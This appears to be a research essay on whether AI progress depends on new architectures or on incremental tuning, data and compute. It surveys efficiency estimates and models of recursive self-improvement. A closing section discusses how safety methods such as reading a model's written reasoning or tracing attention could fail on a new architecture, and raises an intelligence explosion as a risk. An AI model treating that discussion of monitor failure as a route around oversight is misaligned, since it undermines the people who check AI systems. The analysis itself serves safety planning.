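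The evidence from mathematics suggests that the search, the feedback and the goals explain why agents stay close to known methods better than a fixed limit in the models does. It doesn't show that agents would invent architectures if people repaired all three. Researchers could test this by turning parts of architecture design into problems with exact answers. For example, they could ask agents for a fixed-size memory that provably stores more key-value pairs than the delta rule does at the same error, or for a proof that none exists. Small adjustments would get no credit on such a problem, and checking an answer would not require a training run.

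## Whether AI progress needs new concepts

Agents may be able to advance AI even if they rarely have new ideas. AI improved enormously in years when nobody replaced the transformer, and an agent that only tunes and recombines existing methods could speed up that kind of improvement. How much it could help depends on where the past gains came from.

### The argument from incremental progress

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in Anthropic's June essay that breakthroughs like the transformer and mixture-of-experts arrive years apart. They are answering the objection that people still choose the problems, and that this choice may matter most. Between breakthroughs, they say, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work agents now do well. On this view, research progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly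 the results come back.

Favaro and Clark expect AI progress to compound even if agents don't acquire research taste. They argue that if people set directions and agents do the rest, each person can steer far more work than before. However, they report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

They allow that the trend may flatten, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce the judgment of a great researcher. Further progress could then take a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the transformer. They think a plateau is unlikely because none of the capabilities they can measure has levelled off so far.

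### Where the efficiency gains came from

Researchers can check the historical part of the argument by retraining old designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for pre-training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), measuring each improvement by the compute it saves. If an old method needs six times as much compute as a new one to reach the same prediction error, the new one has a gain of 6. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

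Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, and tested improvements in small training runs of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. Together, these improvements, including the switch to transformers, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

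Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, none with more than about 30 million weights, and fitted a curve to each type:

error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. A sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ operations becomes more than 3,000-fold at 1.3 × 10²², the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for a leading model in 2023.

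They estimate a total gain of 3,360 at that scale. Because gains multiply, the table gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| New balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not grow with scale | 2.6 | 12% |

One grade 5 invention accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress. The second-largest contribution shows that a large gain doesn't always need a new concept. An older rule put most of any extra compute into a larger model, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that it should go about equally into a larger model and more training text. That changes a ratio, so it is grade 1 on the scale of novelty, although finding the right ratio took careful research.

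The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a scale the team had measured. But the top two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out a more basic weakness: the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the result depends on extrapolating a line across five more orders of magnitude.

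### Replies and later estimates

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the study by Gundlach and colleagues understates the role of a few big ideas. The study counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed gain of about 2x. Two other studies found that its advantage also grows with compute, and estimated it at 7x and 20x for large training runs.

The main rival explanation is better data. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet their architectures aren't very different. Ho thinks that better data and a few ideas that help at scale both contributed. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes most of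 the progress to data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. The later datasets were larger, and their makers had filtered them much more carefully, for example with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

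This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, because every recipe in the comparison is a transformer. The experiment leaves out the largest architectural change, the move to transformers, and covers only the years after it. For those years it supports Favaro and Clark, because filtering text is incremental work that an agent can test by trial and error. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automated researchers could do much of this work.

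They also warn against dismissing the work on models. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and a comparison at equal compute does not capture this benefit. Filtering may help large models less than small ones, and most of the datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, which cannot be filtered indefinitely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limits on data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but probably not stop it.

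None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning after pre-training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. They appeared in 2024, seven years after the transformer, which supports the claim that big ideas arrive years apart.

The claim that most progress in between is incremental needs a qualification, because much of what looked like a steady stream of small inventions came from putting more compute into one old invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming a fixed twofold gain over them.

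Favaro and Clark are probably right that AI can keep improving without new concepts, as long as compute keeps growing and transformers keep improving with more of it. But growth in compute produced much of the improvement that they attribute to fixing and retrying. If compute stopped growing, agents would have to make up for the lost improvement with small gains of their own.

### How small gains add up

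Small gains can be powerful when they multiply. Seventy independent gains of 1% double efficiency, since 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.01, and 232 of them multiply it by ten. This assumes that the supply lasts. If each gain is 2% smaller than the one before (1%, then 0.98%, then 0.9604%), the gains add up to at most

1% / 0.02 = 50%

and compounding turns this into a total factor of about 1.65. Efficiency never doubles, however many gains the agents find.

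| Number of gains | All 1% | Each 0.5% smaller than the last | Each 2% smaller than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.01 | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| 232 | 10.1 | 3.94 | 1.64 |
| No limit | No limit | 7.35 | 1.65 |

Efficiency can eventually double only if each gain is smaller than the previous one by less than about 1.4%, and it can improve tenfold only if each is smaller by less than about 0.4%. Faster agents reach the limit on total improvement sooner, but they don't raise it unless they also find new sources of gains.

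Real gains also overlap. According to Forethought, the changes that turned the early transformer into the modern one should have given a 3.5-fold gain if their effects multiplied, but they gave only a 1.3-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. If the 232 small gains overlapped to the same degree, they would improve efficiency 1.6-fold instead of tenfold. Patel and Han found less overlap. Multiplying their yearly gains from data and recipes over six years gives a 43-fold gain, but the two together gave only about a 15-fold gain.

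In Karpathy's autoresearch, the 20 successful changes together cut training time by 11%, or about 0.6% per change. At that rate, doubling the training speed would take 120 changes, and about 4,200 experiments if the success rate held. A company could easily run that many small experiments, but it is doubtful that the hundredth change would be as easy to find as the tenth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such improvements would feed on themselves. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or compute only if

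return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of this gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, but it has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

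Even if the loop crosses that threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which agents quickly improve the parts of AI development that take few resources to check and then stall on the rest, much as a faster kernel saves only the time that the kernel used. They expect agents to help most with work such as running finished models efficiently, and less with architectures, which take more resources to test. Progress would then stall on the work where a new concept would be most useful.

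### Cheap experiments and human ideas

Agents could also speed up a paradigm shift without coming up with the idea behind it. Suppose a researcher needs three months to build and test one idea for a new architecture, and one idea in a hundred is a breakthrough. At four ideas a year, a breakthrough takes 25 years on average. If agents cut the building and testing to a week, the researcher can try 52 ideas a year, and the average wait falls to about two years. This assumes that the researcher can think of 52 ideas a year as good as the original four, and that there is enough compute to test them all.

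Muon is a small example of how this could work. People invented it in a contest where an experiment took less than an hour. Agents make many other kinds of experiments just as convenient.

Small tests can still reject an idea that helps only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. One remedy is to test every idea at several sizes and compare how fast the error falls as size increases. The transformer would have passed that test easily, because its advantage over the LSTM rose from about 6 to 28 between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations. Such tests need little enough computing to automate, since the study's final experiments took three days on eight NVIDIA V100s, a chip introduced in 2017. ASI-ARCH and the search that found CFDN both ranked their candidates at a single small size.

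This would still miss some ideas. The older rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text did about as well as Chinchilla's at 10²⁰ operations, and did worse only above that. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Only a company with a lot of compute could have discovered that these ideas work.

More compute can also make up for weak judgment. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so its inventor would hardly need research taste to notice. By the same reasoning, an agent with mediocre judgment and a lot of compute could recognize the value of an idea that a brilliant researcher with little compute would discard.

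*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, a 2026 paper on chip design, goes further. It argues that reasoning models are more likely than human designers to find paradigm shifts, and cites the new strategies that AlphaGo and AlphaZero discovered. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the programs found new ways to play a game that people had defined. In chip design, ArchAgent's cache policies were mostly recombinations of existing ideas. The mixed view, in which people come up with the ideas and agents make them easy to test, fits the record in AI research better.

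### What this means for safety plans

Much safety work assumes that the most powerful AI will be a language model much like today's. Some methods rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Others examine how transformers work internally, or limit the compute a developer may use for training.

If progress stays incremental, these methods will still apply to the models that matter, but agents may improve those models faster than people can test them. If progress needs a new concept, people may have more time, but some of the methods could fail on models that use it. For example, a tool that traces attention heads is useless on a model without attention, and reading a model's reasoning works only while the model reasons in words.

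The mixed view is the most troubling for safety, because a successor to language models could come soon and spread quickly. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that past paradigms took years to mature mostly because people had to build up the compute, and that compute now exists. A company willing to bet on a new design could train it at full scale almost at once. Safety researchers might then have only months to adapt tools that took years to develop. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* suggests that language models might themselves invent a more efficient and more dangerous successor, though presumably only after they surpass human researchers.

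How long a limit on compute remains effective depends on the kind of progress AI research makes. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after five years a run at the cap would match one that used 3⁵ = 243 times as much compute at the start. Forethought estimates that at a fixed, fairly small amount of compute, efficiency has doubled only about every 13 months, which gives a factor of about 25 over five years. Even this slower progress came mostly from the transformer. A cap could therefore remain effective for much longer than its designers feared, unless someone finds a new architecture that works much better below the cap.

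The *AI 2040* plan would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² operations by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because ideas whose benefits grow with scale become harder to overlook as training runs get larger.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) counts new paradigms among the software advances that automated research could bring, and urges governments to prepare now. A sensible plan would include some safeguards that don't depend on a model's design, such as limits on what a system can access, tests of what it does and strong security around its weights. These would still be useful if another architecture replaced the transformer.

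### Early signs of a new paradigm

Falling returns to compute would be one warning of a paradigm change. Alexander argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still gets results, and will search for one in earnest when that stops. A change would become more likely if several companies greatly increased their training compute and their models hardly improved. But it could also come without this warning, because cheap experiments make it less risky to try something new while the old approach still works.

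A new design would be more direct evidence if more than one team found, at three or more model sizes, that its error falls faster with compute than a well-tuned transformer's. Researchers would have to train both models on the same text, since better data can produce a similar gain in efficiency.

Changes in released models are easier to observe but harder to interpret. In 2025 Millidge saw signs that real algorithmic change was picking up, citing DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, Google's Gemma 3n and the growing use of Muon. All of these kept the transformer and gradient-based training. A stronger sign would be a leading model that is no longer trained mainly to predict text, or one that improves with an input nobody has scaled before. Reasoning models met the second condition when they appeared, because their results improved with more computing time per question.
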